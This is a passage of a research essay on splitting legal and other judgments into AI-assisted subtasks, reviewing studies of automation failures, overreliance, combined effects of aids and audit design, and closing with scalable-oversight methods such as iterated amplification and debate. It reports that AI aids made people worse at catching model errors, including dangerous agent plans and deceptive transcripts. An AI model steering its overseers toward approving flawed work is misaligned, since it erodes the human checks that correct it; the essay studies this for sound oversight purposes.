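1. Acquiring information: the machine alerts a doctor to abnormal symptoms.
2. Analyzing information: it combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
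3. Selecting a decision: it recommends a treatment.
4. Acting: it gives the drug through an automated pump.

The machine's share of the work can vary at each stage. At the decision stage, it might list several options, carry out its own choice unless someone objects, or decide and act without involving anyone. A hospital could automate the whole diagnosis and still have a doctor choose the treatment.

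The five subtasks fit these stages only loosely.

| Subtask | Closest stage | What makes it hard to place |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Acquiring and analyzing | Leaving something out already implies a view of what matters |
| Chronology | Analyzing | Putting the detention in May comes close to settling a disputed fact |
| Flags | Acquiring | The label on a flag can express an opinion |
| Draft questions | Acquiring | Choosing what to ask is itself a small decision |
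| Polished reasons | Acting | New wording can change a finding |

A small change in a flag's wording can move its help from one stage of a judgment to another. "Page 12 gives March, page 47 gives May" only draws the judge's attention to the two pages. "Inconsistent account" is analysis, and "serious credibility concern" implies disbelief and comes close to recommending an outcome. A vendor could switch from the first wording to the last in a software update and still describe the product as a flagging tool.

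Polishing comes after the decision, so it belongs to the last stage, yet most people would probably call it the most harmless of the five. When it makes the judge's doubts about the dates sound stronger, it changes the earlier analysis.

In a dispute over credibility, help with analysis can have most of the effect of a recommendation. Once a judge accepts that an account is untrue, there is often little left to decide, whereas a doctor who accepts a diagnosis may still have several treatments to choose from.

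### What happened when automation failed

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage, helped at a later stage or covered more stages. Working by hand ranked zero.

They then ranked the results, giving two systems different ranks for, say, performance only if the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them. Finally, they used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. Tau is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher result, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and around 0 if there is no pattern.

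| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (grasp of what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance while it worked, but left people worse off when it stopped working. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. With more automation, people reported less work in six experiments, no difference in four, and considerably more work in two.

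The pattern was sharpest in the six experiments that compared help with information against help with choosing an action. In those experiments, tau for performance was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. This is the main evidence that the risk rises sharply when a machine starts to recommend decisions.

However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, since the others have no figure for performance after a breakdown. Teams that included Onnasch and Manzey ran both experiments. Tau also measures how consistently people did worse, not how much worse they did, so it cannot show that recommendations are, say, three times as risky as analysis.

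The researchers also concluded that no level of automation is low enough to bring benefits without worsening performance after a failure. Where such failures are a serious concern, they advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

Specialists disagree about how useful such findings are outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because its behavior emerges from many interacting parts. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens defends the trade-off against another critic, Kaber, and argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can address some of Kaber's concerns about the model's usefulness to designers.

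### From control rooms to courtrooms

In the meta-analysis, "failure" meant that the automation broke down completely and people had to take over. The equivalent in the appeal would be an AI system that went offline, so the judge had to read all 400 pages herself, but she would at least know that it had happened. A more worrying failure in a tribunal is a summary that looks normal but leaves out the doctor's letter.

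The results on situation awareness are more relevant here because some experiments measured it by how often people followed wrong advice or missed a problem the system had not pointed out. But these results were less consistent. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two.

Feedback is another difference. A pilot can see the altitude drift, and a plant operator who misses a fault will usually find out soon, so both can learn how far to trust the machine. An asylum judge seldom learns whether she was right, so she could rely on a poor tool for years. This suggests that the experiments understate the danger for her.

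Other differences favor the judge. Operators often have only seconds to react while doing several things at once, whereas she has days, a hearing and a lawyer who wants to correct the record. Most of the experiments used students and only three used experts, although the researchers found no sign that such differences affected the trade-off.

Even help at the earliest stage can do harm, and it seems to have done so when radiologists missed more of the cancers that the software had not marked. The stage model supports being more careful with recommendations, but it doesn't imply that flags are safe.

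### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a more direct comparison. Its goal was to help people who rate AI answers for accuracy, which gets harder as the answers get more complex. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models that high-quality human raters had already labeled accurate or inaccurate. Other people, recruited online, then tried to work out the right label.

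The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict.

The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore tested what kind of AI help would be useful on these sentences. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The ten groups had about 72 people each, and nobody was in more than one.

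Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. This was the only form of help that produced a statistically significant gain. Adding reasoning, verdicts or confidence scores produced no clear improvement over working alone.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right makes the reason clearer. The table compares seven of the nine groups with the group that had no help.

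| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better | Worse |
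| Two full cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest output helped people most when the AI was right, raising accuracy to 84–86%, but it also did the most harm when the AI was wrong. People over-relied on the AI even though the screen warned them in several places that the material could be misleading. A verdict alone did less harm than one with a confidence score or an explanation, perhaps because people had less reason to believe it.

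With quotations but no verdict, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The two figures for people without help imply an overall accuracy nearer 67% than the reported 69.3%, so the size of the gain is approximate.)

The main result is not very strong on its own, because its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. The researchers ran the quotation condition again with 264 people, who were right 75.1% of the time, but many of them had practiced in the earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues also cite Si and colleagues (2023), who found that showing people retrieved passages avoided overreliance in a more general fact-checking task.

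Quotations may also work better only when the AI's confidence is low. On sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was higher, and it was more often right, some of the fuller kinds of help did better. If a tribunal's tool is nearly always right about dates, hiding its conclusions about dates would waste useful information. The assistant for default judgments in Los Angeles gave verdicts along with its quotations, and the students who used it became more accurate.

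The effects of help also changed with practice. In a later round with more experienced raters, those without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence now reduced accuracy overall. An experienced judge may resemble these raters more than the beginners. If so, selected evidence would help her less, and the AI's conclusions could hurt her accuracy more.

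### Showing people several possible answers

An AI can soften a recommendation by offering alternatives. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user, and some were about long stories. The results cover 122 questions on which the model's confidence was low.

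People's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the two answers, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance.

People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers call this overreliance. But people with the AI's help were no less accurate than people without it, even on the questions the model got wrong. Many who accepted a wrong answer would presumably have made a different mistake without the AI.

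The researchers also read individual questions to see what had gone wrong. People seemed to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Suggestions helped most when they made an answer easy to check, such as by pointing to one idea to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, they tempted people to skip the work. Someone reading a 400-page file could face both situations.

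A follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), tested a similar aid on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. People now saw up to three answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from simply choosing its top answer.

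This did not prevent the problem. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the human answer to each question. Where the model was wrong, the human answer was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with it. A second aid divided each question into parts. Where a Gemini model was wrong, human accuracy was 36.2% without this aid and 21.8% with it. Where the models were right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the first aid and 11.5 points higher with the second.

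These figures show how much depends on the quality of the AI. If the model is right in a share p of cases, the three answers change human accuracy by

7.3p − 16.1(1 − p) percentage points,

which is zero when p is about 0.69. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, and human accuracy was slightly lower with its help, 61.7% instead of 62.5%. If the shifts stayed the same, a model that was right 90% of the time would raise human accuracy by about five points. People would still catch fewer of its mistakes, so they would be a weaker check on it even as their average improved.

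Offering alternatives did little to protect people when the model's top answer was wrong. In two of the question sets, when another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked it only 11% and 16% of the time. The answers were in random order, so anchoring on the first one cannot explain this. The model's top answer may have had the most convincing rationale, or people may have been prone to the same mistake.

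The help also seems to have made people more willing to approve plans by AI agents. The human answer was right for 89.7% of dangerous plans without help, but for only 81.2% when people saw the three answers. Accuracy on safe plans was higher with help. For the dangerous plans, this comes close to steering, because the evidence did not warrant approval.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational and do not establish that the aids caused the differences. They sorted questions by the model's separate answers, not by the suggestions people saw. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with the three answers. Poor suggestions could explain much of that gap, because the model that produced them could not search the web, while the version used for comparison could.

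It is also puzzling that people with help were much less accurate on the model's mistakes in this study but not in the earlier one. The earlier study, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, used only questions on which the model was unsure. People without help got 19.3% of the model's mistakes right, which left little room for accuracy to fall with help. The later study included questions on which the model was confidently wrong. Taking a majority of three people may also magnify a shift that affects all of them.

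### Whether selected evidence is easier to resist

The studies give some support to the view that help with evidence is safer than help with conclusions. Only one of the three compared them directly, and it found that quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either one alone when the AI does subtasks instead of the whole task. Shi and colleagues recommend help with evidence as a promising next step but did not test it.

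A quotation is also easier to check and dispute than a confidence score of 65%. The judge can open the page it comes from, and the appellant's lawyer can point to the next paragraph.

But the quotations the AI selected clearly influenced the raters, who never saw its verdict. The researchers estimate that when the verdict was right, the quotations raised the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.45, which is more than the invented step of 0.30 in the asylum example. The AI's choice of quotations seems to have made the difference, because raw search results had no clear effect.

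That influence was beneficial because the evidence was apparently good. The researchers sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by whether its quotations were fair. They acknowledge that the AI could find useful, accurate evidence and still reach a wrong verdict. In those cases, hiding the verdict would remove the mistake and keep the evidence, which may be why quotations did no harm. That result is weak evidence about a tool whose mistake is in what it selects to quote, such as one that quotes both of the appellant's dates but leaves out the doctor's letter.

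None of the three studies tested evidence that favored one side. The raters in the fact-checking study could also search the web, and they checked only one sentence at a time. The judge can look through the file, but might have to read most of it to find out what the AI left out.

An AI's recommendation is at least easy for a judge to recognize as someone else's opinion, and a higher court can ask how much weight she gave it. If the AI supplies only quotations, she may believe the view she forms from them is entirely her own.

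Hiding the AI's conclusion also hides the direction of any bias in the evidence it selects. Suppose the AI has in effect concluded that the appellant is lying and has picked its quotations accordingly. If the judge saw that conclusion, she might wonder what a more sympathetic reader would have picked. Without it, the same quotations could look like a neutral sample. A compromise would be to show her the evidence, have her record a provisional view and only then reveal the AI's conclusion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that asking people for an initial decision before they see AI advice can reduce overreliance. Nobody seems to have tested whether revealing the AI's conclusion afterwards would also help people notice a biased selection of evidence.

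A fairly simple experiment could compare help with evidence and help with conclusions. Researchers would write files with ten facts on each side and have an AI system quote ten of the twenty. For half the participants, it would quote five facts from each side, and for the rest, eight from one side and two from the other. Half of each group would also see a verdict that fits the quotations. The researchers would then measure how much the slant changed people's decisions, with and without the verdict, and ask participants which side they thought the system favored. If the slanted quotations changed decisions about as much without a verdict as with one, but fewer people noticed the slant, removing the verdict would have made the influence harder to detect without making it weaker.

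## Testing several AI aids together

An experiment on one aid cannot show whether five aids together change more decisions than each does alone. Researchers can test this directly by giving some people all the aids and others none, or by varying each aid separately within one experiment. Such tests are rare. A literature search found four experiments that added or removed several parts of AI help, and only one of them used legal documents. A few larger trials compare a whole AI-assisted process with the ordinary one.

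### Summaries and highlighting in one legal task

In the legal experiment, AI highlighting cut law students' working time by about 30%. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, had 206 students read three real complaints, the documents in which a plaintiff sets out a claim. The complaints concerned racial discrimination at work, a dispute within a property company and the collection of a debt. Each student was randomly assigned a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting, both or neither. This factorial design shows what each aid does alone and whether the two interact.

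Students with highlighting alone finished in just under 16 minutes on average, compared with just over 22 for those without AI. The summary alone made no difference to speed. Students with both aids took longer than those with highlighting alone, though this gap could be due to chance. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly.

The students also rated, on a five-point scale, whether the plaintiff should win on the merits. The aids had no detectable effect on these ratings, either separately or together. This is direct evidence against the idea that minor aids readily combine to change a legal judgment. Two conditions even favored a combined effect. Both aids came from the same model, since the shading marked the words that had most influenced its summary. All three summaries also presented the plaintiff's allegations as facts, as in "Defendant discriminated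 against Plaintiff on the basis of his race", so a reader swayed by the wording should have leaned toward the plaintiff every time. But a complaint is already one-sided, so the summaries may have added no slant of their own.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With about 50 students in each group, the smallest shift it could reliably detect between students with both aids and those with neither was roughly 0.3 to 0.55 standard deviations, depending on how closely each student's three ratings were related. That is about 0.6 to 1.0 in log-odds, and two of the invented steps of 0.30 total 0.60, at the low end of that range. When formally testing whether groups performed equally well, Nielsen and colleagues treated differences of less than half a standard deviation as negligible. A shift of half a standard deviation in the judge's decisions would raise the chance of refusal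 from 40% to 62%.

The researchers also used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both judged fit to publish (58 out of 100), so the result applies to good aids. The students had no time limit, kept the full text on screen and used the tool, which predates ChatGPT, for a single session. In a parallel analysis of how they read, highlighting did not lead them to spend more time on the sections it marked. This differs from the experiments in which marks on images narrowed people's search.

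### Adding one part at a time

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a combined effect that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, a puzzle meant to resemble a forensic match. The AI was right 70% of the time. They measured separately how well people could tell real themes from false ones and how much evidence people needed before answering yes (their threshold).

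| AI help | Change in threshold, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Exploration tools only | −0.09 (could be chance) |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would have approved all four kinds of help. But people who saw recommendations said yes on weaker evidence, which shifts mistakes from missed themes toward false matches. In log-odds, the change of 0.19 is about the size of one invented step in the asylum example, and the change of 0.34 is about the size of two.

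Four of the five groups form a 2×2 factorial experiment that varies whether people received a recommendation and whether they had the exploration tools. Separately, the two aids produced changes of −0.19 and −0.09, which add up to −0.28, while together they produced a change of −0.21. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the data fit both simple addition and partial cancellation. The shift was not necessarily harmful, because people without AI were very reluctant to say yes.

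The remaining two experiments also suggest that adding one aid can change the effect of the others. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, adding a confidence score to a verdict seemed to cause overreliance, but the p-value for the combination was 0.042, so the score may have made no real difference. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered logic puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose after the answer and then leveled off, while their confidence rose only after the explanation. Everyone saw the answer before the explanation, so extra time to think may explain some of this. If the pattern is real, a later aid could make a judge surer of a finding without making the finding more accurate.

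*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why more help can do harm. In its model, the AI's information overlaps with the person's, and the person double-counts the shared part. When the overlap is large enough, AI assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. A judge who has read the whole file already knows much of what a summary of it contains, so the overlap is large. A judge who has read little of the file has more to learn from the summary but is less able to notice what it leaves out.

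### Trials of whole processes

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial of a whole assistant, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts to one of three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, with training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The JudgeGPT training increased use of the chatbot fourfold and shifted it from open-ended legal questions toward bounded tasks such as summarizing and improving text, which are subtasks in the sense used here.

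Courts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases, with an increase of 6.3% at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, the judges' writing was rated slightly better, and their language showed little sign of increased gender or religious bias.

The trial's design is suited to measuring combined influence, because it compares all the work of judges who had the assistant with that of judges who didn't. But the number of cases resolved, the appeal rate and the quality of the writing don't show whether the assistant changed who won. A stable appeal rate is weak evidence that it didn't, since a losing party who can't see the AI's contribution has no extra reason to appeal. Better-written reasons could even discourage appeals against wrong decisions. Because the assistant was assigned to judges at random, comparing how often plaintiffs win, or defendants are convicted,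 in each group could show whether it changed outcomes.

Two hiring experiments show that testing one step can miss part of an AI system's effect. Aka, Palikot and colleagues studied a system that interviews job applicants and writes a report for the recruiter in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025). In the first experiment, all 1,108 applicants had completed the AI interview, and the researchers varied only whether the recruiter saw the report. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which group they came from. Of those shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

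The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants, when they applied, either to a group that had to go through the AI interview or to one that didn't. Applicants whom recruiters shortlisted from the AI group passed at a rate 20 percentage points higher than those shortlisted from the other group, though with a standard error of 11.8. This gain looks similar to the first experiment's, but the second design also captured how the interview changed the pool of applicants, since about three-quarters of those invited never completed it. In an asylum system, a test that began with the judge would miss appellants who gave up at an earlier AI step. A test of the whole process, however, can't separate the effect of better information from the effect of more motivated applicants staying in.

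Testing the parts separately is sometimes enough to predict how a whole arrangement will perform. Agarwal and colleagues first measured how often people classified statements correctly at each level of AI confidence. From that alone, they predicted the accuracy of five arrangements, which differed in what people saw and in whether the AI decided some cases itself. All five predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the results. But they tested only one aid, an estimate of the probability that a statement was true, so the predictions did not have to account for interactions between aids.

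### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tribunal randomly assigns appeals to a judge with AI help or a judge with a clerk's help and compares the refusal rates. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If the two rates are p and q, each group needs about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)² appeals.

Using the rates from the invented log-odds example gives very different requirements for different tests.

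| Comparison | Refusal rates | Appeals per group |
|---|---|---|
| One AI subtask and none | 47.4% and 40% | about 700 |
| All five AI subtasks and none | 75% and 40% | about 28 |
| All five AI subtasks and four | 75% and 69% | about 870 |

The number of appeals needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, so detecting a shift about one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many appeals. An auditor with a limited budget could therefore approve every part of a process that would fail as a whole. With 100 appeals per group, a test of one subtask has only about an 18% chance of detecting its effect. If the auditor tests all five subtasks in separate samples, the chance that all five pass is more than one in three. A test of the whole process with the same 100 appeals per group would almost certainly detect the combined effect.

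Larger samples do not solve the problem if the auditor also tolerates small effects. If the rule allows each subtask to shift the refusal rate by up to ten percentage points, every subtask passes, however many appeals the auditor examines, yet together they shift the rate by 35 points. A tribunal could instead set one limit on the shift caused by the whole process.

Testing all the subtasks together cannot show which one is responsible for an effect. To find out, the tribunal can use a factorial design, which randomly assigns each subtask in each appeal to the AI or a clerk, independently of the other subtasks. Five subtasks give 32 combinations, but every appeal contributes to the estimate for every subtask. Detecting an interaction between subtasks takes about four times as many appeals as detecting a main effect of the same size. The tribunal must also decide whose earlier work the AI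 uses in later subtasks. If a clerk writes the summary but the AI drafts questions from its own discarded summary, the AI's summary still affects the hearing. It may take less work to test the whole process first and test the subtasks separately only if it fails.

Comparing refusal rates also misses influences that cancel out, as the five steps of 0.30 nearly do when their directions are random. To detect them, several judges could independently decide copies of the same files, like the paired committees suggested for the ICLR trial. Let p now be the chance that a given file is refused with the clerk's help, and q the chance with the AI's. Two judges from different groups will then disagree more often than two from the same group, on average by exactly (p − q)². Opposite shifts cannot cancel because the difference is squared. In the example, the extra disagreement is only about 2.2 percentage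 points, and finding it would take roughly 2,700 files with four judges each.

The same method can compare two AI systems, with one as the reference process. To save effort, a tribunal can first run both systems on its old files and compare the outputs without involving judges. Judges then need to make new decisions only on files where the summaries, flags or questions differ materially. This would show how much the decisions depend on the choice of vendor, but it would miss any bias that both systems share.

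### Effects that change with use

A judge may use an AI system differently on the thousandth appeal than on the first. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects. To illustrate them, suppose judges refuse 40% of appeals if they have never used AI, 60% the first time they use it, 75% after a year of use, and 50% if they then lose access.

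- The *immediate effect* is the change on first use: 60 − 40, or 20 percentage points.
- The *habituation effect* is the further change from repeated use: 75 − 60, or 15 points.
- The *global effect* is the total: 75 − 40, or 35 points.
- The *skilling effect* is what remains when the AI is gone: 50 − 40, or 10 points.

A one-day experiment would measure the immediate effect and miss nearly half of the total. A trial that randomized each appeal could also understate the effect, because the same judge would decide some appeals with AI and others without. If regular use had changed the judge's habits, the trial would compare 75% with 50% and show a difference of 25 points instead of 35. The Dane County bail study randomized hearings before the same judge in this way. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier analysis of that trial found no evidence of carryover between decisions, although its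 test may have been too weak to detect it.

They propose a design in which some judges always have the AI, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. This design can estimate all four effects, but less precisely than a simple two-group comparison estimates the global effect. It would also need many judges over a long period. Their framework covers a fixed algorithm that makes a single recommendation. A tribunal whose vendor updates the model every few months would therefore have to separate changes in the judges from changes in the tool.

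There is some evidence that people adapt quickly. Benk and Miller's participants solved 20 puzzles, and those who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, had lower thresholds in the last ten than in the first ten. The groups without recommendations did not lower theirs. Participants got feedback only on the first ten, so the lower thresholds may partly reflect what they had learned about the AI's reliability.

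Withholding the AI in a few randomly chosen cases is a simpler way to monitor its influence. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) did this with 228 critical care physicians, who chose treatments for up to six difficult fictional patients. Each physician saw AI advice for all but one patient. Experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

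Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it 26.8% of the time, while unaided physicians chose it 8.0% of the time. The advice clearly influenced them but did not make their choices worse. They made the best choice in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. When the advice was poor, many physicians seem to have improved on it by choosing a similar but better treatment. Some reported that the advice made them reconsider the case.

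Less prescriptive help did no better. Physicians who saw two or three options chose the best treatment 47.9% of the time. Those who saw only options to avoid chose it 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those with a single recommendation. These results count against the view that an aid is safer the further it stays from a conclusion. They also show that experts can correct an explicit recommendation, though a treatment they disagree with is easier to notice than a letter that a summary left out.

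If a tribunal withheld the AI from one appeal in ten, it could detect a shift from 40% to 75% after about 17 appeals without AI and 150 with it. It would have to withhold the AI from all five subtasks at once, and the result would still understate the AI's total influence if the judges' habits had changed. The cost would be modest, because a clerk would do the work in those appeals. Some appellants might object to having their type of help decided by chance, especially if one type turned out to be better.

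### Judging before consulting the AI

A judge who records a view before seeing any AI work can compare her final decision with it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show that answering first can protect people from the AI's mistakes but also lead them to reject its correct advice. They analyzed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting fake videos and predicting rearrest. People switched only 34% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted their first answer, and kept their answer 80% of the time when the AI contradicted it and was wrong.

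Out of 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with people in about 21 and wrongly disagreed in about 13. Its advice corrected about seven mistakes and caused about three. People rejected most of the bad advice, but they also rejected correct advice in about 14 cases. These figures do not show how the same people would have responded if they had seen the advice first.

If the asylum judge needs the AI's summary to learn what is in the file, her first view will already reflect that summary. To form an independent view, she would have to read the central documents first. This takes time, so a tribunal could require it only in a random sample of cases, or in cases where the outcome is especially uncertain.

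The recorded views would also help measure combined influence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which people gave a prediction and their confidence in it before and after receiving advice from one or several AI systems. The change between the two answers measured their reliance on the advice. In court, though, a judge may also change her mind because of something the appellant says, so the tribunal would need to know how often judges without AI change their minds, and in which direction.

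### Combining separate judgments

Another safeguard keeps the AI's work away from the human. Berger and colleagues simulated an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The simulation used existing data covering more than 41,000 human decisions. On average, the arrangement was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice, and it did better in all ten datasets, though by only 0.2 points in one.

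The gain came from cases the AI got right, where the arrangement was right 10.4 points more often than people with advice. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did 11.9 points worse. On these averages, it is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and in the datasets the AI was right 77% of the time. A tribunal that cares most about catching the AI's mistakes might still prefer the advice. The arrangement also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were barely better than chance, and the arrangement did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons.

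Jain and colleagues let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw quotations selected by the AI. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, which may have inflated the results. Agarwal and colleagues also let the AI decide the clearest cases, and found almost no further benefit from combining people's own probability estimates with the AI's.

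In these arrangements, the AI gives a verdict and sometimes settles the case, so it has open power instead of hidden influence. That doesn't suit a tribunal that adopted subtasks so that a judge would make every decision. It would suit the tribunal better to have two judges decide the same appeal, one with all five AI subtasks and one with a clerk, and a third judge resolve any disagreement. Nobody seems to have tested this. Doing it for every appeal would be expensive, but doing it for a sample would provide both a safeguard and a measurement.

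### Using different systems for different subtasks

A tribunal can also split the five subtasks among different AI systems. One reason is that models may favor their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated the selection of four résumés from a pool of ten. Five had summaries written by people, and five had summaries of comparable content written by the model making the selection. An unbiased selector would choose two of each on average, but the models tended to favor their own. A model that checks a draft against its own earlier summary might similarly approve the draft too readily.

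Using a different model for the check would remove this problem, but not the errors that the models share. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Mixing systems also makes faults harder to trace. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes hiring software assembled from several vendors' tools, in which the source of a bias is hard to isolate. If a tribunal bought its summarizer from one company and its question-drafting tool from another, each company could truthfully report that its own product had passed its tests. Neither could test the whole process alone, so the tribunal would have to do that itself.

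## Task decomposition in AI oversight

When a tribunal splits a judgment into subtasks, small influences may add up unnoticed. Researchers in AI safety have proposed splitting judgments to address a different problem, which is that AI systems increasingly produce work nobody can judge as a whole, such as a very large computer program. They hope people can still judge such work by checking one small step at a time.

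*Scalable oversight* means using AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Developers need these judgments to train AI systems as well as to check them. If people approve of work that only looks good, training will produce more of it. *Task decomposition* is one method of scalable oversight. Someone breaks a question into smaller ones, people or AI systems answer them separately, and someone combines the answers.

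### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, suggest training an AI system on the answers of a person who has several copies of that same system as assistants. One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. People may judge such designs badly, and learning from experience would mean waiting ten years to see how each design turned out. In *iterated amplification*, training repeats four steps:

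1. A person breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each.
2. Copies of the AI system answer the smaller questions.
3. The person weighs the answers and picks a design.
4. The AI system learns to predict the answer that this team reached.

To save human time, a second model learns to imitate the person's part.

At first the copies of the system are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the system has learned those answers, it can help with slightly harder questions, and so on. If all goes well, it ends up answering roughly as a huge team of people would if each person worked on a small part of the question.

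The method assumes that a person with several copies of the system does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since the system can learn even from a team that does 10% better. But nothing outside the process measures whether an answer is right. Weighing cost against usefulness in step 3 is a value judgment, and if the person does it badly, the system will learn to do it badly too.

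Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The system learned to solve them almost as quickly as it did from a list of correct answers. Errors built up slightly from one level to the next, because solving a hard puzzle required correct answers to several easier ones. A hand-written program split the puzzles, so the experiments could not show whether people can usefully split real questions.

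### Debate

In *debate*, AI systems argue about a question and a human judge decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that said the most true and useful things.

Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The judge has heard only one line of argument, not everything relevant to Alaska and Bali, but each debater had a strong incentive to attack the other's weakest point.

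A mathematical example shows how one small check can settle a large claim. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are really 25, and the judge has time to check only one number. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 15 up to 50 and 10 above, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to a half she has miscounted. She then splits that half in the same way. After at most seven rounds they reach a single number, such as 91, which Alice must claim is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. For the numbers up to a million, 20 rounds would be enough.

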